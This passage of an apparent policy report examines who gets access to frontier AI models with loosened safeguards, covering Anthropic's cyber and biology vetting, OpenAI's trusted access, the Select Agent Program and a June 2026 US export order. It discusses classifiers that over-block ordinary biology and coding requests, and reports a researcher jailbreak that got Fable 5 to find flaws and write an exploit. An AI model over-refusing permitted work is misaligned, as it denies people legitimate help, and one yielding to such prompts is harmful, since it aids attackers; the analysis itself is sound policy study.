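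A rejected applicant keeps any lower tier they qualified for and can apply again after seven days. In July, when the programme still covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* had an appeals section with a form, and Anthropic admitted there that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. By December, the equivalent page had no appeals section, and Anthropic recommended a new application with stronger evidence. Reapplying is more useful to an applicant who forgot a document than to one whose reviewer misread adequate documents.

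Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Tying withdrawal to misconduct gives users some protection, but Anthropic decides whether misconduct occurred.

### What each credential stands in for

Reviewers cannot inspect an applicant's intentions, so Anthropic has to rely on facts that it can check and that tend to go with good intentions. Any such test will reject some honest applicants and accept some dishonest ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people apply and ten are criminals. A check that catches eight of the criminals but also fails one in ten honest applicants will turn away 99 honest people and let two criminals through.

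Whether that trade-off is justified depends on how much harm a criminal could do with the model and how much harm those 99 defenders would have prevented. Better data on error rates would make that calculation more precise, but someone would still have to decide how many honest people to reject to stop one dishonest one, and how much it matters if most of those rejected are poor, self-employed, or from the same few countries.

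**Government ID.** Everyone who applies, for themselves or for an organisation, needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. This makes it harder to use a false name or return after a ban, and it gives investigators a lead if an approved account is used in an attack. But Anthropic cannot tell from an ID what its holder plans to do. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts IDs from "most countries" but rejects digital ones, which excludes people from the remaining countries and some who have no physical ID to hand. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym also have a problem, because the name on any supporting evidence must match the name Anthropic is checking. TechRadar reported in April that some users objected to handing over an ID at all. An outside company, Persona, stores the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems.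 If the automatic check fails repeatedly, an applicant can ask Anthropic's staff to review the case, an option Daybreak's support desk does not offer.

**Business registration.** A registration number identifies a legal entity that Anthropic can hold to a contract. Small testing firms without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, so that people can't found a company and immediately use it to get access. The rule uses age as a substitute for a track record, which works badly for a new firm started by experienced testers, because it looks worse on paper than a shell company that has been idle for a decade. Many open-source projects have no legal entity, so their maintainers have to apply as individuals and can get no further than Defense Access.

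**Professional certificates.** Testers earn qualifications such as OSCP and GPEN by passing exams in attacking computer systems. A certificate is good evidence that someone belongs to the profession they claim, and probably that they won't bring down a client's network by accident. It isn't evidence of honesty, and a certified tester who turns to crime is more dangerous than an amateur. A certificate mostly reassures Anthropic that the holder has put time and money into a lawful career and would lose it by misusing the model, though self-taught testers can have just as much to lose. A company's in-house team may offer published research, conference talks or a redacted test report instead of certificates. But a small testing firm must have at least two certified testers unless it has an accreditation or another of the proofs that Anthropic accepts from established firms.

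**Industry bodies and public records.** An established testing firm needs only one of several proofs, which must be in the firm's own name. It can be a full member of FIRST, an international association of security response teams, or hold an accreditation such as CREST or one from a government scheme such as Britain's CHECK. It can also be one of the organisations that assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, or have a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw. In most of these cases, Anthropic relies on another body's examination of the firm. The CVE credit is a much weaker check, since it shows only that the firm found and reported a flaw, but accepting it gives small firms a way to qualify. National schemes mostly help firms that do business in those countries.

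**Background checks** are aimed at insiders, the people Lindner was worried about. Anthropic doesn't carry them out. Instead, an organisation attests that it runs its own, and the rules don't specify how far back a check should go or what should count against someone. A check for past offences will miss anyone who hasn't yet committed one. It can also exclude someone convicted of a teenage prank twenty years ago, or a recent immigrant whose record is hard to obtain.

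**Data retention.** Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. This is a condition of access rather than evidence about the applicant. It lets the company monitor what users do and rely less on guessing in advance how they will behave. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says specialists accept closer surveillance in return for access without filters. Anthropic still has to distinguish attacks from authorised imitations, which is hard because the imitations are designed to look like attacks.

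Data retention is awkward for anyone who owes confidentiality to others, such as a tester whose client has an unrepaired flaw. Some organisations have an exemption and can keep it. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with zero data retention by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Customers would store the records in infrastructure they control. Both arrangements are for organisations, so a lone researcher with the same duty must accept the standard terms or go without access.

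Some grounds for refusal concern the applicant's country and customers more than its conduct. In October, Anthropic said on its programme page that it considered the laws an organisation operates under, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It also took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. There are decent security reasons for both policies, but deciding which governments are likely to abuse a tool is a political judgment, and Anthropic makes it while reviewing its top tier jointly with one government. By December, Anthropic had removed these passages from the page. It may still apply the criteria, so a firm could meet every published requirement and be refused under one that is no longer published.

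### Three applicants

Consider three applicants who are equally honest and skilled. All of them do penetration testing, so all of them want Red Team Access.

An established firm with 60 testers and a CREST accreditation finds the process easiest. An administrator applies from the firm's account, gives its registration number and links to its entry in the public directory. The firm attests that it has the required security controls, which it probably put in place years ago for its banking clients. A decision should take two weeks but currently takes longer, and the firm can use Defense Access while it waits. Its 60 testers fit within the limit of 75. The firm can't use the model on clients' systems until Anthropic approves the service it sells, and that approval takes about another week. Its clients may see only the finished reports.

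The second firm is two people who left a larger one six months ago. Both are certified, their public website describes their services, and a client will vouch for them. The firm fails because it was registered less than a year ago. Anthropic can give them Defense Access, which lets them analyse malware and confirm that a reported flaw is real, but not carry out the tests they founded the company to sell.

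Their one way to avoid the age rule is to find a flaw and have the CVE catalogue credit their firm. That credit is one of the proofs Anthropic accepts from established firms, with no minimum age. A flaw that one of them reported last year under her own name doesn't count. Either way, they will have to attest to controls designed for larger employers, including background checks, which they would have to run on each other.

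The independent researcher has reported flaws for ten years and has more CVE credits than both firms combined. She shows her passport, takes the selfie, describes her work and should hear back within two days. She gets Defense Access, but no evidence will get her more than that, because Anthropic, like OpenAI with Daybreak Red, doesn't accept individuals for this kind of work.

The reason for the rule is that colleagues in an organisation may notice if someone is misusing the model, and the organisation has a reputation and assets to lose. But if the researcher registers a company and reports her next flaw in its name, she can apply as a testing firm. She still has no colleagues to watch her and no more assets than before, and the background check is a check on herself. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and a reviewer might well turn down a company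 of one, but that decision would rest on the reviewer's judgment rather than on the criteria.

### Why a list is better than an invitation

Still, the two-person firm is better off than it was in April. It knows what it lacks and can work out when it will have it. Under Glasswing, it could only have lobbied Anthropic, competing with companies that employ people to do that.

Anthropic can also check the evidence independently, because it asks for links to public registries and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. An impostor can write a convincing account of their security work in minutes, but would struggle to get into an accreditation body's directory. Checking documents also takes far less time than choosing partners. If Anthropic is right that hundreds of thousands of people and organisations need these tools, some fairly mechanical test is unavoidable. Publishing the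 rules also makes them easier to criticise, since anyone who thinks that one year is too long, or that a CVE credit is too easy, can propose an alternative.

Outsiders still have no control over the list. Anthropic wrote it and has revised it several times, and each revision changed people's chances of approval. Approval has also become valuable as an endorsement. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, the security company Secure.com told customers that its acceptance was "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". If customers come to expect such an endorsement, a firm that Anthropic rejects could lose business as well as access to a tool. Axios noted that selective access also helps AI companies make money from their most powerful models, so Anthropic is judging applicants who are also its customers.

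People who don't apply can still use the public models, which review code and help to repair known flaws. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce the number of harmless requests these models block, but until it does, a student who wants to learn how an exploit works can't get help from them.

When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be ideal to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could maintain the list of credentials and hear the two-person firm's complaint about the one-year rule. In October, Anthropic instead brought the US government into decisions on the top tier and kept control of the other two tiers.

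## Biology research: company approval beside public licensing

OpenAI and Anthropic both let some life scientists past the safeguards that stop their models from helping with sensitive biology. Governments had to decide whom to trust with dangerous biology long before AI companies did. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax or Ebola needs approval under the Federal Select Agent Program, a statutory licensing scheme. Biology therefore allows a direct comparison between a company's approval and a public licence.

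Vetting is difficult here because ordinary medical research can look like weapons work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

### What biologists cannot get without approval

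In August, after asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, Anthropic rewrote the rules that Fable 5's biology classifier learns from and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. A biology teacher should now get Fable's own answer to most classroom questions without applying for approval.

Professional biologists gained much less. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a large fraction of dual-use requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and drug design still go to Opus 5, and the company doesn't recommend even Fable 5.2 for professional biology. The classifier also reads uploaded files and search results, so a scientific paper can trigger a block even when the question would not. Anthropic charges customers for requests that the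 biology classifier blocks before the model writes anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the company's safeguards, but legitimate researchers pay it too.

Anthropic's own protein designers said in June that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design ten times faster, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. If that is even roughly right, a laboratory with access has a large advantage over one without it.

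### The two companies' programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". This is more cautious than its June promise to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether. On 27 August Anthropic said it was setting up access for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. It didn't explain what part officials would play in choosing participants.

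Anthropic's usage policy for all customers mentions the programme but leaves eligibility to "program-specific eligibility criteria", which the company can revise without changing the policy. On its help page for Fable, Anthropic still promises to publish details of eligibility and how to apply. The promise may be out of date, but a biologist who goes to that page after a blocked request won't find out where to go next.

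OpenAI offers several routes to access for biology research. The one with the fullest public terms is *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a form through which organisations can apply to use the company's mainline models for biology. The form directs those who need GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, to a separate application. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route, for "select institutions" that already have service agreements. These institutions apply through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse anything associated with weapons or other acute risks.

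Someone who fills in the public form must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation, so an unaffiliated virologist can't qualify. The organisation describes its planned work and may use the models only for activities in the approved application. These can include vaccine development, public health, data analysis, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence". An investment firm can qualify because diligence would cover checking a biotech company's science before buying a stake.

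OpenAI also asks about controls on insiders: channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone breaks the terms and a third party sues, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

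### Why the project must fit the institution's mission

OpenAI requires a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission", so a reviewer can compare the application with that mission instead of relying only on the applicant's own account. A reviewer can easily see why a cancer institute would want help designing proteins, but a freight company asking about virus transmission would need to explain its request. The requirement also makes it harder for an employee to use a respectable employer's name for a private project, because OpenAI accepts only work that the institution has authorised.

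People have abused institutional names before. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post on the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. A reviewer who looked up the laboratory would have caught him.

Checking that a project fits an institution's mission does much less to stop someone who works at a real institution. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. But if the FBI was right, the attacker's research fit his employer's mission. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian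 biotechnology enterprise. OpenAI's questions about insider controls address the risk of a malicious employee better than its mission test does, but neither is much use against a government that controls the whole institution.

The burden falls mainly on honest people in unusual positions. An independent researcher has no institutional mission for her work to fit, and OpenAI's form gives her no way to show her record instead, however good it is. Anthropic does admit individuals to the lowest tier of its cyber programme. If she founded an institute, its mission statement would prove nothing, because she would have written it herself.

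A new institute therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as its founders' publications or its funders. It may also want to do something new to its field, but mission fit favours work similar to what the institution already does. For example, a computer science department moving into vaccine design would be a plausible and useful applicant but would score poorly on mission fit.

Suppose a public health laboratory of six people in Malawi wants help developing a test for a local outbreak. Its mission is suitable, but it may have trouble documenting its status in a form that a reviewer in San Francisco can verify. With six staff, it can hardly separate duties or spare someone to watch for insider threats. Promising to cover OpenAI's legal costs would also be far more daunting for this laboratory than for a drug company. The rules don't explicitly exclude it, and OpenAI might well approve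 it, but the rules are written for organizations with more administrative staff.

Affiliation also matters when the stakes are lower. In August Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but only a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution could register a team. Any researcher, however, could apply for larger grants of free usage. Anthropic can judge the person and the project when the risk is wasted money. It has stronger reasons to want an institution behind someone who asks for help with toxins, but those reasons support extra checks on individuals more than refusing to consider them.

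### How the Select Agent Program licenses a laboratory

When Harris ordered his plague bacteria, US law did so little to control possession of such bacteria that prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress ordered controls on transfers in 1996. After the anthrax letters, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the rules to possession and use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme for threats to human health, and the Department of Agriculture for threats to animals and plants.

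The scheme is based on a published list of roughly sixty viruses, bacteria, other organisms and toxins. For the part of the list covering threats to human health, the health secretary must consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The secretary must review that part at least every two years. The most dangerous entries, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, form a "Tier 1" with stricter security. Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, so a principal investigator can keep up to a gram of ricin without registering.

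A laboratory that wants to work with anything on the list applies for a certificate of registration. It names the agents, the rooms, the work and every person who will have access, and appoints a "responsible official" to answer for compliance. It also needs written plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers only what the laboratory has declared.

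The FBI then checks each person against criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records. Federal law disqualifies some people outright, including anyone who has been convicted of, or is facing a charge for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, uses drugs unlawfully, has been committed to a mental institution or was dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. It also disqualifies citizens of countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they are US permanent residents. Officials have more discretion over someone an intelligence or police agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep watching for changes.

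Inspectors can visit without notice. The agencies may refuse or revoke a registration if the laboratory doesn't meet the requirements, if one of the people responsible for it is disqualified, or if the agencies consider this necessary to protect public health and safety. The last ground is broad, but the laboratory has 30 days to appeal the decision in writing to the department, and an individual who has been denied access has 180 days.

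After that, either can go to court. If disclosing evidence could harm national security or an investigation, the government may show it to the judge but not to the applicant. When the judge thinks the applicant needs some of it to respond, the government can supply a version with the sensitive parts removed or summarised. An outside reviewer of failed Daybreak identity checks could work in much the same way.

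### What licensing costs and what it misses

Scientists have complained about the burden of the programme since it began, and some evidence supports them. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. The research funding spent per paper rose two- to fivefold, and authors left the field faster than those studying a comparison bacterium outside the programme.

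More encouragingly, the same study found that the number of papers and authors grew and that research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeping institutions. Government funding for biodefence rose steeply in those years, which explains much of the growth. It may also explain some of the extra cost, since new laboratories take years to produce results. The figures are therefore a rough guide to the effect of the rules alone.

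A licence also doesn't guarantee competence. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground, a registered facility, had for years been sending out live anthrax spores that it believed it had killed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the programme, also ran some of those laboratories. The two agencies had reduced this conflict of interest, for example by having the Department of Agriculture inspect the CDC's laboratories, but the auditors wanted a more thorough solution.

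*Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a National Research Council committee report, criticized appeals over the FBI check as amounting to a search for factual errors. Such an appeal can't help someone whose decades-old conviction is recorded correctly. The report recommended letting people explain the circumstances.

### The six questions

**Who writes the criteria.** Congress set the main grounds for refusal, and the agencies fill in the list through regulations open to public comment. OpenAI writes its own terms and can amend them by posting a new version online. The public rules are harder to change for the worse on a whim, but correcting a bad one takes years.

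Federal agencies decide on registrations, and the FBI checks individuals. OpenAI decides on its own applicants, while Anthropic's August announcement left the government's role unclear. Both systems have conflicts of interest. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own drug discovery programmes. A biotech firm that asks Anthropic for access may therefore be describing its plans to a competitor. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has misused an application, but auditors objected to a similar conflict at the CDC without waiting for proof of abuse.

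The public scheme is clearly better at giving reasons and allowing appeals. A pathologist rejected under it can eventually take the government to court, whereas OpenAI's terms for biology research provide no appeal.

OpenAI and the Select Agent Program can both revoke access immediately. OpenAI may suspend access "in its sole discretion" to protect the safety of its services "or its business", and it owes no refund. The Select Agent Program has no equivalent to the business reason, and its officials have to justify a suspension under the regulations if the laboratory appeals.

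The public scheme is in some ways harsher than company approval. It excludes people because of their nationality or a past illness, without assessing whether they are dangerous, and a refusal closes off lawful access everywhere in the country. A scientist whom OpenAI rejects can still apply to Anthropic. But the 2002 law requires a "lawful purpose" rather than one that matches an employer's mission, and individuals may apply for registration, though few could afford a suitable laboratory.

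**Changing the default.** Outsiders have some influence over the list. They can comment at each review, and anyone can ask the agencies to exempt a weakened strain. In January 2025 the government removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, after scientists had argued for years that the restrictions held back vaccine research. Working with them no longer required registration. Anthropic's August update did something similar for ordinary biology questions, but Anthropic alone decided whether to make it.

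### Where a list of pathogens stops being a guide

Pathogens are physical objects that can be listed by name, so an inspector can open a freezer, count the vials and compare them with the records. The programme mainly regulates who has which pathogens, though it also requires special approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

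No one can write an equivalent list for a model's answers. Instructions for growing cells or stabilising a protein may help someone make a flu vaccine or a weapon, and a careful attacker can split a project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's classifier blocks requests based on an estimate of their likely purpose, with a margin that also blocks some requests the company considers very probably benign. A regulator could publish the principles for deciding what to block, but applicants would still not know in advance whether a particular question would be blocked.

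A list is also slow to cover new dangers. A model might help with an organism that nobody has listed, or that doesn't exist yet. And when the government withdraws a registration, it can order the laboratory to destroy or transfer its cultures, but nobody can take back an answer that a user has already read.

A model is easier to supervise than a laboratory in one respect, though, because the company can monitor every request as it arrives, while an inspector sees a laboratory for a few days every year or so. Relying more on that monitoring and less on paperwork would help the six people in Malawi. It would also give the company a detailed view of unpublished research, which is a serious drawback if the company develops drugs itself.

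A public licence for AI help with biology could borrow the Select Agent Program's written grounds for refusal and its appeals process without copying its list of organisms. But it would have a weaker mandate than the programme does. Congress answers to American voters, and the programme mostly governs laboratories in the United States, while OpenAI and Anthropic serve scientists in many countries. If the US government took over the approvals, a laboratory in Malawi would gain a right of appeal but still have no vote on the rules.

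## June 2026: the US government decides who may use two models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department controlled who could use Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals, then approved a list of American organisations for one of the models, and finally lifted its restrictions with conditions attached. The administration also vetted the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Shevlane had suggested that governments, rather than developers, could set the standards for who gets which capabilities. In June the US government took over the decision with a few hours' notice, under a law that had never before applied to access to an AI model.

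### The warning and the order

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. A person close to the company said it had first tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

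Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials, who encouraged him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's leading models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

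The two sides disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness and that he refused. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic was happy to discuss the problem, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The government may have had a second motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials feared a group linked to China had got hold of Mythos, though it was unclear which group or how.

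At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and those it employed. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no details. It said officials had told it only orally about a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

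Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Officials have not published evidence that would let others check their case.

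### Why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people don't state their nationality when they open an account. Anyone can disguise their location with a VPN, and location would have been the wrong test anyway, because the order covered a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle but not an American living in Toronto.

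Business customers made the problem harder, because many had built Anthropic's models into software their own staff used. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised such companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to work out which of their foreign employees could reach the models, even indirectly. Anthropic decided it could obey only by turning off both models worldwide.

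Lutnick's order did not mention Mythos Preview, an older model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly and provided to members of Project Glasswing. After the public lost access to the newer model, which had strong safeguards, some members could still use Mythos Preview, Techzine reported, citing Bloomberg. The industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that it still had access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had recently received an invitation to join the project but now learned that it could not. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept access.

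### A partial return, then a conditional one

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable for a few more days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than they trusted Anthropic's classifiers.

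Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and a share of its computing power (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

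The company had meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. These private talks between the company and a government department had changed the default for every user of Fable 5, including programmers uninvolved in the dispute.

### OpenAI's first twenty customers

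On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, to what it called "a small group of trusted partners". The administration had requested the limit but not ordered it. About 20 customers had approval at first, and OpenAI named none of them, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI shared names with the government, which gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

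The limit also applied to versions of the models with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. A security team that had passed OpenAI's checks for its trusted access programme therefore also needed approval from US officials, who had published no criteria.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a general release within weeks. But it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

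The limit lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did more testing, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would put the models on general release, and it did so on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

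A week earlier, Lutnick had written on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. The two statements concern different companies, and only Anthropic had received an order. But OpenAI had just seen its rival lose two models and had good reason not to treat a request as optional. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House hearing in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to use if they did not follow the voluntary route.

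### The legal powers

Export controls stop companies from sending sensitive goods, software or know-how to certain places and people without a licence. They can also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

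Normally a company can look up which exports need a licence. But the Commerce Department can also impose a new licence requirement on a single company by privately sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

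Lutnick cited two legal provisions in his letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One is a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that he used a rule about particular countries to restrict nationals of every country.

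The harder legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives answers but not the weights. The Harvard essay compares this to cloud computing, which the department has treated as a service outside these rules, and calls the government's likely reading "a considerable stretch". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to that reading. He thinks the weights clearly qualify as technology, so the rules would cover foreign employees who handle them. Some answers might qualify too, if they contain information needed to develop controlled products such as software for cyberattacks. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

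### What the government did not publish

The Commerce Department never published the June order, the technical evidence behind it, or the names in the annex. Anthropic and the government have described Anthropic's commitments only in outline. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sought more information with twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who in the administration would decide.

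At the July hearing, Kessler denied that a phone call had led to the order and said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also said the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed it, because an "is informed" letter doesn't require such a review. The review is routine for ordinary licence applications.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. A working jailbreak is dangerous to publish, and thieves could use a list of everyone with access to Mythos 5 to choose which accounts to steal. But officials could have stated how serious a jailbreak must be before they act, and what a company must do afterwards, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

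### Whether the government had a better claim than the companies

The first argument for a government gatekeeper is that Americans can vote out an administration that handles AI badly. Congress also questions the administration's officials and sets their budgets, as it did with Kessler's bureau. It can call OpenAI's staff to testify too, but it doesn't set the company's budget, and voters can't remove its managers. In June, though, voters who wanted to reward or punish the administration's licensing policy would have struggled to tell what it was, because the administration contradicted itself. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump invited companies to submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release and explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence, but ten days later his commerce secretary imposed one.

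A better argument for the government's authority is that it comes from a statute. Congress gave the Commerce Department its power over exports, while a company's usage policy rests only on its ownership of the model and a contract with its users. Even Amodei had argued that month that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, provided the law guarded against favouritism. The legal objections matter here because a statute lends legitimacy only to what it authorises, and if access to a hosted model isn't an export, Congress never approved this use of the power.

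In theory, the courts can answer that question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to cancel the order. But the text of the export control act on GovInfo shows that Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual duties to consult the public and the usual route to judicial review. Challengers can still argue, as Legion did, that officials went beyond the act. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, having already got what he wanted from Anthropic. Anthropic had no appeal like the one open to a laboratory that loses its anthrax licence, and its customers were even worse off because the letter was not addressed to them.

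OpenAI's customers were in an even weaker position. They had no order to challenge because officials had only made a request, and the White House denied approving anyone. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the system since Mythos as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A two-person testing firm that fails Anthropic's one-year rule can read that rule, but an organisation that failed to get onto either list could not find out what it lacked.

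Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the order as the cautious choice if officials believed that a jailbreak gave foreigners dangerous capabilities, since it stopped access first and left the technical dispute for later. This is a strong argument for a pause of a few days, because an attack can't be undone. The argument weakens the longer the technical dispute lasts, and it doesn't justify restricting only one company if rival models could do the same things.

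Critics suspected that the export order came from a grudge against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials had wider concerns about cyberattacks, though they treated OpenAI more gently. In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He was praising the company's conduct towards the administration, which is little evidence of whether its models are safe.

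### Nationality as a credential

There are legitimate reasons to consider an applicant's nationality. A foreign government may be able to pressure its citizens, particularly if their families still live there, and American prosecutors can't easily reach someone in Moscow who misuses a model. The rules for dangerous pathogens also use nationality, but only for a few countries.

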